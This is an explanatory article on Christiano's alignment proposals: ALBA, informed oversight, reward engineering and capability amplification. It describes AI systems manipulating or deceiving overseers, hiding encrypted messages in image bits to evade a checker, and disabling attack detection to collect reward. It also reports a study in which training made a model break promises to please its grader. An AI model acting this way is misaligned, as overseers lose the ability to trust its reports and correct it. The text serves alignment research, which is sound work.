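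Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000 and that B¹ makes 200 calls to A¹ for each rating. If A² takes 5,000 actions, B¹ rates about five of them. Those ratings take 1,000 calls to A¹, and Hugh rates about one of those calls. Before then, Hugh has to rate A¹ often enough for it to be useful at all.

### Why each decision stands alone

Each episode in ALBA consists of one decision and one rating, so an agent has no incentive to accept a low rating now for higher ones later. Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for MONA, showing that an agent trained with it has no incentive to control states or rewards beyond its current step, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all later ones.

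The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever rates the current step. ALBA guards against this by keeping the agent less capable than its overseer, which is the purpose of the limit cⁿ. Programmers might limit a learner's capability by using a smaller network or stopping its training early. Without the limit, A¹ could become much cleverer than Hugh while he was still its only overseer, and it could find actions that look good to him but aren't.

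Throttling relies on capability behaving like a single quantity that programmers can raise gradually. But a small network might be poor at arithmetic and excellent at sounding persuasive. In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, deception and detection improved at different rates as general ability rose, so limiting general ability would not guarantee the overseer an advantage. Christiano later thought of capabilities as only partly ordered, so that given two agents, neither has to be more capable than the other. Throttling is also harder when a single agent helps to rate its own actions, as Arthur does in the 2014 loop, and this is one reason to prefer separate generations.

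### Learning from rare ratings

A B system thinks for much longer than the agent it rates, so it can't rate everything the agent does. ALBA therefore needs a learner that receives a reward in only a small fraction of episodes but performs well in all of them. Christiano called this semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Amodei and colleagues included the same difficulty among their five research problems as "scalable oversight". It arises whenever the true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often.

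One approach is to train a model on the rated episodes to predict ratings, then use its predictions as rewards in the unrated ones. The learner can still learn from the unrated episodes which situations arise and what usually follows from an action. But the learner then depends on a learned substitute for its overseer, which can make errors that no rating has yet corrected.

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalized a related problem. Designers may be able to measure a system's reward in an instrumented laboratory, but not everywhere it will later work. The system first learns in a few "labelled" settings where the reward is available, then has to learn from experience in a wider range of settings where nobody can evaluate the reward.

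ALBA's version is easier in one respect, because the program picks episodes for rating at random. The rated episodes are therefore a fair sample, and an agent that can't predict which ones will be rated can't behave well only in those. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If A² makes a certain serious mistake once in 100,000 episodes and p is 1 in 1,000, B¹ will rate that mistake on average about once in 100 million episodes.

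### Annotated functional programming

A B system gets its extra ability from the way it organizes many short calls. Christiano's method for organizing them was annotated functional programming. In functional programming, a computation builds new values from old ones and never alters existing ones. The annotations describe in ordinary language what each piece of the computation is supposed to be.

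Christiano's code for ALBA, which he published on GitHub as *paulfchristiano/alba*, includes a rough version of the method. An agent sees a series of messages, each made of text and pointers to other messages or agents. It can open a message, ask a new or existing agent a question, or reply. If it asks a new agent "what is #1 plus #2?", #1 and #2 point to messages that the new agent can open if it needs them, so a question can refer to a long document without containing it.

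Nothing in this memory ever changes. If one agent sends a question to agent @7, the reply comes from a new agent, @8, which remembers the exchange. Agent @7 stays the same and has no memory of answering. Anyone who wants to continue the conversation has to address @8.

This is an awkward way to program, but it fits how ALBA assigns ratings. Aⁿ receives a separate rating for each decision, so its overseer has to be able to judge each decision separately. If A¹ could write on a notepad that every other call shared, whether a note was good would depend on who read it later and what they did next, which Hugh couldn't see. With fixed values and annotations, he only has to judge whether A¹ gave a sensible answer, or asked a sensible next question, given the request and materials it had. Farquhar and colleagues similarly advised, for MONA, making each step the largest unit that designers can evaluate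 accurately.

Some operations are still hard to judge on their own. *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems* discusses one of them, deciding what to keep from one episode to the next. An agent can usually store all its observations, such as photographs. But it can't run every possible computation and store the results, so somebody has to judge which computations are worth running now for later use. That may depend on how the agent thinks. Two students preparing for the same exam would get little from each other's mental work, because it would be in a foreign mental language. If the operators don't know what kind of mind they are storing things for, they can keep whatever any candidate mind would find useful, but the resources needed grow with the number of candidates.

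The operators needn't decide at the start what strong agents should store. They decide for weak agents, which then help decide for stronger ones. Anyone who expects bootstrapping to work in general should expect it to work here too. The post still calls this one of the "most magic" parts of ALBA and a good guess for where most of the alignment problem might lie.

Longer episodes would reduce the amount an agent has to carry over, but they would require more oversight. An episode ten times as long takes about ten times as much work to rate. The learner would need fewer ratings, but not ten times fewer, so the total work goes up. Longer episodes can also bring back an incentive to influence later questions, which is absent when each episode is a single decision. An agent that answers several questions in one episode could give a manipulative answer to the first to make the next ones easier,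 unless the operators fix the questions in advance.

### Two lemmas and an induction

Christiano's argument that ALBA produces a safe agent uses the phrase "aligned at capacity c". The researcher Stuart Armstrong criticized the phrase in *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?*, and Christiano replied that it describes an agent that tries to do what people want on every input and has competence c. An aligned agent can still make many mistakes, as long as they come from inability.

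With this phrase he could state two claims:

- **Oversight Lemma:** if Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned at capacity cⁿ or above, then an agent Aⁿ that is limited to capacity cⁿ and trained on its ratings is aligned at capacity cⁿ.
- **Bootstrapping Lemma:** if Aⁿ is aligned at capacity cⁿ, then Bⁿ is aligned at the higher capacity cⁿ⁺¹.

They fit together as an induction, an argument that establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Hugh is the starting case, on the assumption that he is aligned with himself and has capacity c¹:

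B⁰ aligned at c¹ → A¹ aligned at c¹ → B¹ aligned at c² → A² aligned at c² → … → Aᴺ aligned at cᴺ

Training on ratings makes an agent faster than its overseer but isn't meant to make it more capable, and some ability may be lost in training. All the gains in capability come from letting the fast agent run for longer, so they have to exceed those losses.

Nobody had proved either lemma, or defined capacity or "trying" precisely enough to begin a proof. The Oversight Lemma is plausible where a more capable overseer can tell good decisions from bad ones, but even a cleverer overseer may not know what the agent knows. The lemma also requires the agent to behave well on inputs that never came up in training, because the definition covers every input.

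The Bootstrapping Lemma rests mostly on the common experience that people make better decisions when they have more time, some notes and a few assistants. A commenter under Armstrong's post pointed out that nobody had a definition of "better", and that the best anyone could do was look at the process and judge that it should do better. The lemma also requires thousands of well-meant small decisions to add up to a well-meant large one. Christiano had already said that his largest worry about internal approval-direction was that they might not.

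Even if every step raised the agents' capacity, it might stay below a fixed limit, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which never reaches 2. Small chances of failure can also multiply from level to level.

### Cost, open problems and code

Christiano argued that ALBA could cost little more than ordinary reinforcement learning. The finished agent needs no overseer to run. During training, the extra cost of each episode is roughly

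p × k calls to the previous agent,

where k is the number of calls that go into one rating. In the shop example this comes to 0.2 calls for every action. If B¹ needed 2,000 calls to rate a reply, it would come to 2, and oversight would cost more than the agent it oversees. Ratings have to become rarer as overseers think for longer, so the efficiency of the whole procedure depends on how well agents learn from rare ratings. Programmers also have to pay for training the earlier agents, though these may be cheaper because they are weaker. Christiano later put figures on these costs.

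The January 2017 slides give the standard he had in mind. He started from a "benchmark" AI, built from whatever ingredients actually work, and asked for an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the ingredients improve. The problem differs for each kind of AI, and ALBA addresses it for model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without building an explicit model of its surroundings to plan with.

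Christiano's slides list these problems as unsolved:

- The expert must be able to train a weaker agent.
- Learning must be robust.
- Learning must work when ratings are rare.
- The human and the agent, given more time, must outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned.
- The method needs more work before it extends to anything beyond model-free reinforcement learning.

The first and fourth items are close to the two lemmas, so at this point almost the whole argument was still open.

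The code in *alba* made the proposal precise without solving these problems. Its main function takes a human and a number of levels and returns an agent that is supposed to be aligned with the human but much smarter. Christiano used a placeholder for the powerful learning algorithm the procedure needs, so the function won't work until somebody supplies a real one.

A second version does run. Instead of learning, it memorizes what the overseer did in each situation and asks the overseer about any situation it hasn't seen. The user plays the human, typing commands to open messages, ask questions and reply. Since memorizing doesn't generalize, the user eventually has to handle any new problem, and Christiano wished users "good luck getting it to do anything". Running the program can test whether the definitions fit together, but not whether an agent trained this way would be capable or safe.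 He wrote that the system had "deal-breaking problems" and definitely wouldn't be aligned if someone used it with powerful AI. In the long run, he expected either to fix them or to learn that ALBA was unworkable.

### Whether "aligned" means anything apart from capacity

Armstrong thought ALBA was good in practice but had conceptual problems. He didn't believe that "aligned" has a meaning separate from capacity, so it made no sense to him to take an aligned agent, increase its capacity and still call it aligned.

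In his example, r is a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have imagined. Hugh trains A¹ with a reward r₁, B¹ trains A² with r₂, and so on. If people don't look for exotic test cases, the best they can hope for is that these rewards approach r. Eventually some Aⁿ is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer doesn't object because the two share the same objective. Aⁿ then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness, and goes on maximizing r. No agent's goal drifted at any stage, so the failure at Aⁿ can also be traced to A¹, or to Hugh, who trained it.

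Christiano answered that questioning his abstractions was very reasonable, and that his whole approach might well break down there. But he thought the objection failed if "aligned" means that an agent is doing its best to do what people want. If Bⁿ⁻¹ chooses r when people can plainly see that maximizing r would be worse for them than keeping control, then Bⁿ⁻¹ isn't doing its best. It might still fail for other reasons, such as not knowing how to tell the next agent to leave people in control. Christiano wanted to deal with such failures one at a time.

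Another commenter thought that people usually wouldn't notice a reward conflicted with human interests until the damage appeared. The commenter asked whether finding out what people really want was any easier than assuming a first AI with a friendly goal. Christiano replied that he didn't know what the commenter wanted even in everyday matters, but could easily imagine trying to help them get it, even if they were an alien whose mind worked nothing like his.

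Christiano also gave a supervised learner as an example of a weak system that is basically trying to do what he wants, but said it might generalize catastrophically to situations it hadn't seen. Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considered this a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could treat separately because it could happen even with the correct reward. Armstrong disagreed, because he saw no need for anything as complicated as ALBA if there was nothing wrong with the reward.

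A third commenter thought Armstrong had misdescribed the procedure. Each agent in ALBA maximizes only its next rating, so its plans can be only as good as those ratings. If the ratings are good only in ordinary circumstances, the agent should be basically incompetent elsewhere, and so unlikely to take over and then pursue r skilfully. Each amplified overseer is also supposed to consider more consequences than the last, so the ratings should improve in strange situations instead of settling on r. Armstrong replied that this was roughly how he would run ALBA in practice.

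The commenter's correction seems right about planning, and it weakens the takeover story considerably. But Armstrong's point about testing still holds. Christiano's definition requires good behaviour on *every* input, and watching an agent handle ordinary inputs can't establish that. So although the definition is meaningful, the people running ALBA have no obvious way to check whether an agent satisfies it before they increase its capacity.

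### Taylor's assessment of the agenda

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who wasn't working at MIRI at the time, reviewed ALBA and its rationale in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*. Taylor treated the agenda as a strategy and deliberately caricatured its assumptions. In this caricature, powerful actors first gain influence and only later spend it on what they value, so good actors can copy the methods bad ones use and keep their own values for later. This matches Christiano's approach of taking a system that would do harm and looking for an equally powerful one that would do good.

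Taylor thought the division was roughly right for fully automated systems but wrong for systems that include people, because power can corrupt people. Taylor also thought powerful actors might coordinate instead of competing. Christiano mostly accepted the description of his position, but said he didn't assume coordination was impossible. He thought a weak actor who stood to gain from unrestrained competition would stay out of any agreement without extremely generous terms, and he couldn't see what would change this except force. He regarded alignment as a first line of defence, or a complement to regulation.

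Taylor's main technical criticism was that ALBA can match only rivals that rely on learning. A system can learn to recognize objects because feedback is available, but philosophy has no such feedback. People can rate philosophical answers, but they need some way of reasoning to do so. An AI might also become powerful because its designers copied the organization of the brain, let it evolve in one large world, or understood reasoning well enough to program it. ALBA offers no aligned counterpart to any of these. Christiano agreed that learning wasn't the only source of progress. He put it first because it was the dominant component of powerful AI, posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion, and was where he got stuck whenever he tried to analyse the alternatives.

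Taylor also doubted that anyone could analyse ALBA formally. To show that amplification works, a theorist would need a model of people as reasoners with limited computing power, under which something like HCH succeeds, and evidence that real people fit the model. Without these, the case for ALBA is only that amplification and oversight plausibly work, and Taylor found that such arguments give researchers little to act on. Christiano was more hopeful. He didn't expect a formal proof that amplification works either, but thought researchers should aim for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each. Despite these doubts, Taylor said ALBA had significantly improved their own understanding of alignment, and praised Christiano for attempting the whole problem when other agendas produced lists of questions.

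A long exchange in the comments was about how anyone could come to trust a B system's deliberation. One reader thought researchers could either work out what good reasoning is or show that the system reaches much the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating in ideal conditions. The reader expected neither to be possible in time. Christiano thought a weaker standard would do, in which the AI is competent and helps people stay in control while they do their own reflecting. He argued that people rightly trust a toaster or a physics textbook without a philosophical account of how it was made. The reader answered that long experience shows ordinary textbooks to be safe, and that a subtle error in one matters more when a superintelligent rival could exploit it.

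The same reader made a more specific objection to meta-execution, Christiano's later form of annotated functional programming. When people hear an argument or learn something, their minds change in ways they can't fully describe. A system that keeps only what an agent can write down, and discards the rest every ten minutes or every day, may never reproduce what one person would think over a longer period. This objection is a particular problem for ALBA, which also relies on separate, written steps so that an overseer can rate each decision. According to the reader, Christiano was by then beginning empirical work on capability amplification.

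## Whether an overseer can know enough to judge

ALBA's Oversight Lemma assumes that a more capable overseer can safely train a less capable agent. This is probably the weakest step in the early proposals. An overseer can be smarter than an agent and still not know something the agent has noticed. Choosing the top-rated action makes the problem worse, because it favours actions the overseer overrates.

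### Two parties with different evidence

Suppose Hugh has to choose between two suppliers. On a scale from 0 to 1, supplier Y is worth 0.6. Supplier X is worth 0.9 if its customer reviews are genuine and 0.1 if they are fake. Hugh has read the reviews and thinks there is a 90 percent chance they are genuine. Arthur has read them too, but while sorting the mail it noticed that several reviewers share an address with X's office, so Arthur puts the chance at 20 percent.

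Hugh's rating of X = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Arthur's own estimate of X = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Arthur acts on its prediction of Hugh's rating, so it chooses X, although its own evidence favours Y.

Now suppose Hugh also sees the addresses and will telephone the reviewers until he knows the truth. Arthur can't predict what Hugh will find out, so it expects him to rate X at 0.9 with probability 0.2 and at 0.1 with probability 0.8, an average of 0.26. Arthur's prediction of Hugh's rating now equals its own estimate, and it chooses Y.

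This is the condition behind Christiano's post "Adequate oversight": the overseer must be better informed than the agent about which actions are good. If V is the value of an action, and Hugh's evidence includes all of Arthur's, then

E[ E[V | Hugh's evidence] | Arthur's evidence ] = E[V | Arthur's evidence]

The equation fails when Arthur knows something relevant that Hugh doesn't.

Even if such cases are rare, they can determine which action Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur considers 1,000 actions and Hugh judges 990 of them correctly, rating none of them above 0.9. He underrates five of the others, and rates the last five at 0.95 when they are worth 0.1. An action picked at random has a 0.5 percent chance of being one of those last five, but the top-rated action is always one of them.

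### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Christiano posed this as a separate problem. A judge B, which is smarter than an agent A and makes good decisions, gives each of A's actions a reward between 0 and 1. Training adjusts A to earn more reward, and B can take as long as it likes to evaluate an action. The problem is to arrange the evaluation so that A earns the most reward by making good decisions.

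In Christiano's example, an agent, A, has to draw an original picture but instead copies an existing one with some changes. A needs to look at only one picture, but B may have to consider every existing picture to find the source. B's greater intelligence doesn't remove this disadvantage, because the computation that produced the picture is evidence about its quality, and only A has that evidence.

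The same year, MIRI made the problem one of eight research areas in its second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Its version of the example is a system that writes novels and disguises a plagiarized one by rewriting it. A text search would miss the copy, but a person with both books side by side would see it.

A made-up example shows how large the disadvantage can be. Suppose A can write a passable original novel, which B rates 0.5, or rewrite a good existing novel, which earns 0.9 if B misses the source and 0 if B finds it. The library holds a million novels, and B has time to compare the manuscript with 1,000 of them, so it catches one copy in a thousand.

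expected reward for copying = 0.999 × 0.9 ≈ 0.90

expected reward for an original = 0.5

A does better by copying unless B catches more than 44 percent of copies. Catching that many would take B about 444,000 comparisons per manuscript. A more capable B can compare books faster, but A needs only one book to copy from, however large the library grows.

Taylor and colleagues added a less realistic case in which extra intelligence hardly helps. System A generates pictures of cats, and B must check that A isn't sending messages to a third system, C, in the lowest-order bits of each image. Those bits should look random. If A encrypts its messages with C's public key, they look random too, so B can't tell the difference without C's private key. B could block this channel by overwriting the bits with random ones, but it would first have to suspect that channel.

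Taylor and colleagues distinguished informed oversight from the scalable oversight problem of Amodei and colleagues, where the difficulty is the effort needed to provide feedback. In informed oversight, feedback may be plentiful and easy to obtain, but it can be wrong because the system is complex and possibly deceptive.

One reader of the republished posts couldn't see why original art mattered and asked for an example with higher stakes. Christiano gave the example of an AI that defends its owner's computers. If the owner gives it a high reward whenever no attack seems to have happened, the AI can earn that reward by disabling whatever would reveal an attack. Similarly, an AI meant to acquire resources could convince its owner that he had them.

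### Refusing what the overseer can't follow

The same reader suggested a simple precaution: the overseer should give a low rating to any action whose rationale they don't understand. The 2014 agents were supposed to work this way, and amplification could later expand what the overseer is able to understand.

Christiano thought this would rule out too much. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who insists on knowing the reasons can never approve them. By the time amplification has made those reasons clear, a stronger agent will have found better actions that are even harder to explain. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, he gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and see what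 happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

If the overseer approves actions because they have worked before, the original problem returns, since the agent may know why they only *seemed* to work. The reader replied that people take the same risk, since someone who tries many ways of protecting a network may settle on one that merely confuses the attack detector. Christiano answered that the danger comes from a powerful search. A person who works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why it should succeed, whereas training searches a vast number of possible policies and keeps those that score well.

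It is also hard to say which actions an overseer understands, because the overseer foresees only some of the consequences of any action. The precaution seems reasonable for an early, limited system, but it doesn't meet Christiano's aim of keeping a safe system nearly as useful as an unsafe one.

### Looking inside the agent, or asking it to explain

One remedy is to show B how A chose its action. This is easy if A uses an external memory or an attention mechanism, which determines what parts of its input it draws on, because B can then check which paintings A looked at. It is harder if A memorized a painting during training, because the copy is spread across the numbers that make up its network. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the methods available in 2016 for visualizing or approximating what a network does, and judged that none yet dealt with a capable system that might manipulate its supervisors.

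Another reader pointed out that A might fool B without trying to. Training rewards any line of thought that scores well, and an innocent-looking one could happen to trigger a flaw in B's judgment. B could then read all of A's reasoning and find no hostile intention in it. A researcher working on the problem replied that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer could inspect successive versions for flaws as they developed, but conceded that how to recognize an attack was still very much an open question.

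The other remedy, which Christiano proposed, is to train A to output both an action a and a report r that helps B evaluate the action. If A writes a novel, r might list the books the novel borrows from. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano put this version of the problem first on a list of research he hoped to see funded.

The two outputs conflict, because an honest report can lower the rating of the action. In the library example, suppose a copy that A confesses to is worth 0.1. A bonus for helpful reports might seem to solve this, but B has to decide which reports are helpful:

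- If B pays the bonus for any report that looks complete, A can copy a book, report that it used no sources, and collect the bonus as well as the 0.9.
- If B pays only for reports that change its verdict, the bonus has to exceed 0.8 before confessing beats keeping quiet. A then earns more than 0.9 by copying and confessing, and still only 0.5 by writing something original.

The second arrangement at least lets B know what happened, but it doesn't teach A to write. Christiano thought that training an agent for both tasks would need a new approach. Taylor and colleagues also asked what form a report should take. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not hidden messages, and an offence nobody has thought of may need another kind of report. Debate, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, gives a second AI a reason to point out what the first left out.

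### Reward engineering

Informed oversight is part of the larger task of turning what people want into a number that a learning algorithm can maximize. Christiano called this task reward engineering, borrowing the name from Daniel Dewey. Arbital's *Reward engineering* (2016), a short post from January of that year, uses the term for any method that replaces a hard-to-optimize objective with an easier substitute that is itself learned. In a generative adversarial network, for instance, one network learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool another that tells real images from generated ones. Christiano hoped for similar techniques that would make better use of a small amount of human feedback. He also liked the topic because it seemed likely to stay relevant as AI techniques changed.

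Christiano later compared B's direct ratings with two alternatives. The first is for A to imitate B, but A may not be able to. Suppose B stacks blocks quickly and its tower stands 99 percent of the time, while A's tower always falls at that speed. A should stack slowly, but B never does, so A learns to stack quickly and its towers fall. Imitation by adversarial training also has the plagiarism problem, because the network that compares A's pictures with B's may not detect that A's are copies. The second alternative is to infer B's goals from its behaviour and reward A for serving them. But a learned formula for scoring behaviour is itself a judge, and it can miss the same things. He therefore found direct ratings more promising unless somebody solved that problem.

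In another post he set the hardest problems aside and listed six that he considered relatively straightforward:

| Difficulty | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Effects may take decades to appear | The overseer includes a prediction of them in the reward |
| Ratings are noisy and inconsistent | Compare two actions instead of rating each alone |
| The agent is unsure what the overseer values | Measure everything against a fixed yardstick, such as a dollar |
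| A few decisions matter far more than the rest | Train on those more often and scale down their rewards |
| Almost every possible action is worthless | Give hints early in training, such as partial credit |
| The true reward is slow to compute | Compute it rarely and learn from unrated episodes too |

When two options differ only slightly, comparing them directly avoids most of the error in evaluating each one separately. For example, an overseer deciding whether Alice should have a cup of coffee could estimate her happiness in a year with and without it, then subtract, but each estimate is likely to be wrong by much more than the effect of one cup. Comparisons can also be used to reward two agents that propose competing actions. The agent proposing a receives C(a, a′) and the agent proposing a′ receives −C(a, a′), where C(a, a′) is how much better the overseer thinks a is than a′. When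 neither agent can improve on its proposal, neither is proposing anything clearly worse than an alternative it could think of.

Measuring the value of decisions in dollars can distort an agent's planning. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the overseer will decide a dollar is worth a thousandth of what it is worth now. Every decision would then be worth a thousand times as many dollars, so this case gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 in the agent's calculation, against 0.99 for the ordinary case. The agent therefore plans mostly for the unlikely case. Christiano suggested using a mixed basket of goods instead, because its value would be more stable.

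He set aside the problems of informed oversight, capability amplification, and securing the rating process against an agent that looks for flaws in it. He hoped that an overseer who was smarter than the agent and could watch it think would recognize an attack on the rating process in time, so his defence against deliberate manipulation also depends on informed oversight.

### What a model learns from its grader's score

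*Reward Function Design* restates the difficulty in terms of dishonesty: to the learner, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research studied a related possibility in a model during training. They tested whether training on a grader's score teaches a model to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards, which they called reward-seeking.

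They couldn't measure it by watching ordinary behaviour, because a model that serves its grader and one that serves its users act alike whenever the two want the same thing. Nor could they simply tell the model what the grader wanted, since models sometimes recognized such statements as a test. Instead they changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. For a style f,

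gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. An earlier design that described only one party's wishes had failed because models assumed the other parties wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, which the researchers attributed mainly to that version's training.

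They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

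Coding style is harmless, so they repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of each checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other believed the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

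| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure and reasoned that the grader would only run the tests. It then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

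Models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research supplied two such models. After the training that taught them to cheat, the average gap on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for the first and from 2 to 15 for the second.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but it comes from one run and mostly from short tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about graders, although Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase and found that none explained it adequately.

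The result is less direct evidence against approval-direction than it may seem. An approval-directed agent is supposed to follow its overseer's ratings, and when the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did. The problem arises when the rating and the intention differ. The researchers created that difference deliberately in the experiment. In Christiano's scheme, it arises whenever Arthur knows something that would have changed Hugh's rating. An agent that has learned to follow the rating will then act against what Hugh would have wanted.

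Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because an agent that pursues high ratings and one that serves Hugh earn the same reward wherever Hugh judges correctly. Where he judges wrongly, the agent that pursues ratings earns more. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account of the work, warned that penalizing bad behaviour might only change a model's beliefs about what earns reward. It recommended that developers look for reward-seeking during training, since a reward-seeking model may also do well on safety tests.

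## Capability amplification and the reasons for going beyond approval

An overseer can judge an agent's actions only as well as he understands them, even if he knows everything the agent knows. In a post of 2 October 2016, Christiano looked for a standard of good behaviour without this limit. He asked for a procedure that turns any policy into a better one, instead of trying to define a good policy, and called this problem capability amplification.

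### Why the other standards run out

Christiano later used city planning to explain the difficulty. An AI that imitates planners can't lay out a district better than they would, and one trained on their approval is rewarded only for merits they can see.

The city could instead reward plans for how the district turns out. It would then have to spend billions of dollars building each district and wait to see the results, and a learning algorithm may need thousands of examples. Christiano accepted that philosophers might define good planning by its consequences over decades, but he thought those consequences were of little practical use in machine learning. Simple goals, such as minimizing the chance that a bridge falls down, are easier to train on but omit most of what people want.

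Christiano considered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, the most plausible alternative to amplification, but he thought it still faced hard philosophical problems and would probably need something like amplification anyway. He also didn't want to settle for human-level judgment, because doing so would give up a great deal of value and could last only while everyone with access to AI agreed to hold back.

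### From bootstrapping to a separate problem

In 2014 Christiano didn't yet treat strengthening the overseer as a separate task. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, he wrote that it came "almost for free" once the overseer, Hugh, could consult the agent, Arthur, while rating Arthur's actions. He didn't explain how Hugh should use Arthur's help. If Hugh asks poor questions or can't combine the answers, his judgment doesn't improve, and training Arthur on his ratings won't improve it.

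ALBA included a separate step for strengthening the overseer, but tied it to one way of organizing an agent's calls. The 2016 post left the method open and alternated two tasks, amplifying a policy and using the result to train a faster one:

A₀ → amplify → A₀⁺ → train → A₁ → amplify → A₁⁺ → train → A₂ → …

Amplification makes a policy more capable and much slower. Training produces a fast agent that can do the tasks that its slow overseer can do and the learning algorithm can learn. Repeated training without amplification would therefore produce weaker and weaker agents. Because the two problems were separated, researchers could study amplification without training anything, by having people play the weak agent.

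In March 2017 Christiano described a danger of merging the tasks again, so that one agent trains while helping to produce its own rewards. If the agent learns to distort the rewards, the distorted rewards can reinforce that behavior. To prevent this, Hugh could sometimes judge without the agent's help or consult an older copy of it. Christiano still expected the merged version to be more practical, because training a long series of agents might take too many resources.

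He had called the process "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", but dropped both names as too broad. People use "bootstrapping" for many things, and "policy amplification" could also mean making a policy more reliable or more resistant to attack, which he treated as separate problems.

### Salt and sugar

Christiano's example is a question-answering system A that doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person has twenty seconds to find out and can ask A other questions:

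1. The person asks how to quantify solubility. A answers that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
2. The person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and A answers 360 grams.
3. The person asks the same about sugar, and A answers 2 kilograms.

Dividing 2,000 by 360 gives about 5.6, so the person replies that sugar is about six times as soluble. A⁺ is the whole arrangement, and A⁺(Q) is whatever answer the person has reached on question Q when time runs out. A could already supply the facts, and the person chose the questions and compared the answers.

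A⁺ can also give a wrong answer when A alone would have admitted that it didn't know. If A had answered the second question with 36 grams, the figure for a tenth of a litre, the person would have reported that sugar is about 56 times more soluble.

### What counts as better

The general definition covers policies that act as well as those that answer questions. A⁺ alternates between receiving an observation and producing an action. The people implementing A⁺ may run and copy any number of agents that use A, do some of the thinking themselves, and use any other tools they have. For concreteness, Christiano assumed that A takes one second per episode and that A⁺ has a day, or 86,400 seconds. After that, A⁺ does nothing in response to further observations, so one way for a policy to be better is to handle longer tasks.

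The process can start from the empty policy ∅, which never does anything. Calls to ∅ are useless, so ∅⁺ is whatever people can do in a day from scratch.

Christiano wrote A ⪰ B for two policies if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they think might arise in practice. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as one policy that is better at chess and another that is better at cooking. A reader mentioned averaging over situations as an easy way around this, but called it a much weaker standard. Under an average, a policy could make up for a rare disaster with good results elsewhere.

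An amplified policy is too slow for everyday use, so a fast one has to replace it before the next round. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that people can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C is reachable from A if

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Christiano restated this as a chain of policies in which each is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. A reader pointed out that this is too lax when some policies are unranked. If A⁺ is better at chess and B is better at cooking, B is no better than A⁺, but A⁺ can't do everything B does. The condition should be

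Aᵢ⁺ ⪰ Aᵢ₊₁ for every step i in the chain.

Another reader noticed that a chain may pass through a policy that is worse than the amplified one before it. The worse policy might amplify better, and the definition gives no way to find such a policy. This isn't a problem if amplification is monotonic, meaning that a better policy always has a better amplification. If A⁺ ⪰ B, then A⁺⁺ ⪰ B⁺, so replacing A⁺ with B never leads to a better amplification. Christiano later listed monotonicity among the properties he wanted. It isn't guaranteed, because a person may make poor use of an assistant whose answers are too subtle for him.

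### Obstructions

Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅. An obstruction, which prevents this, is a division of 𝒜 into a lower set 𝓛 and an upper set 𝓗 such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗.

If ∅ is in 𝓛, no policy in 𝓗 is reachable from it, because a chain from ∅ into 𝓗 would need a step from a policy in 𝓛 to one in 𝓗, and the obstruction rules out every such step. Conversely, if some policies are unreachable from ∅, we get an obstruction by letting 𝓛 contain ∅ and everything reachable from it, and 𝓗 contain the rest. If the amplification of a policy in 𝓛 were at least as good as some policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable too, which contradicts how we chose 𝓗.

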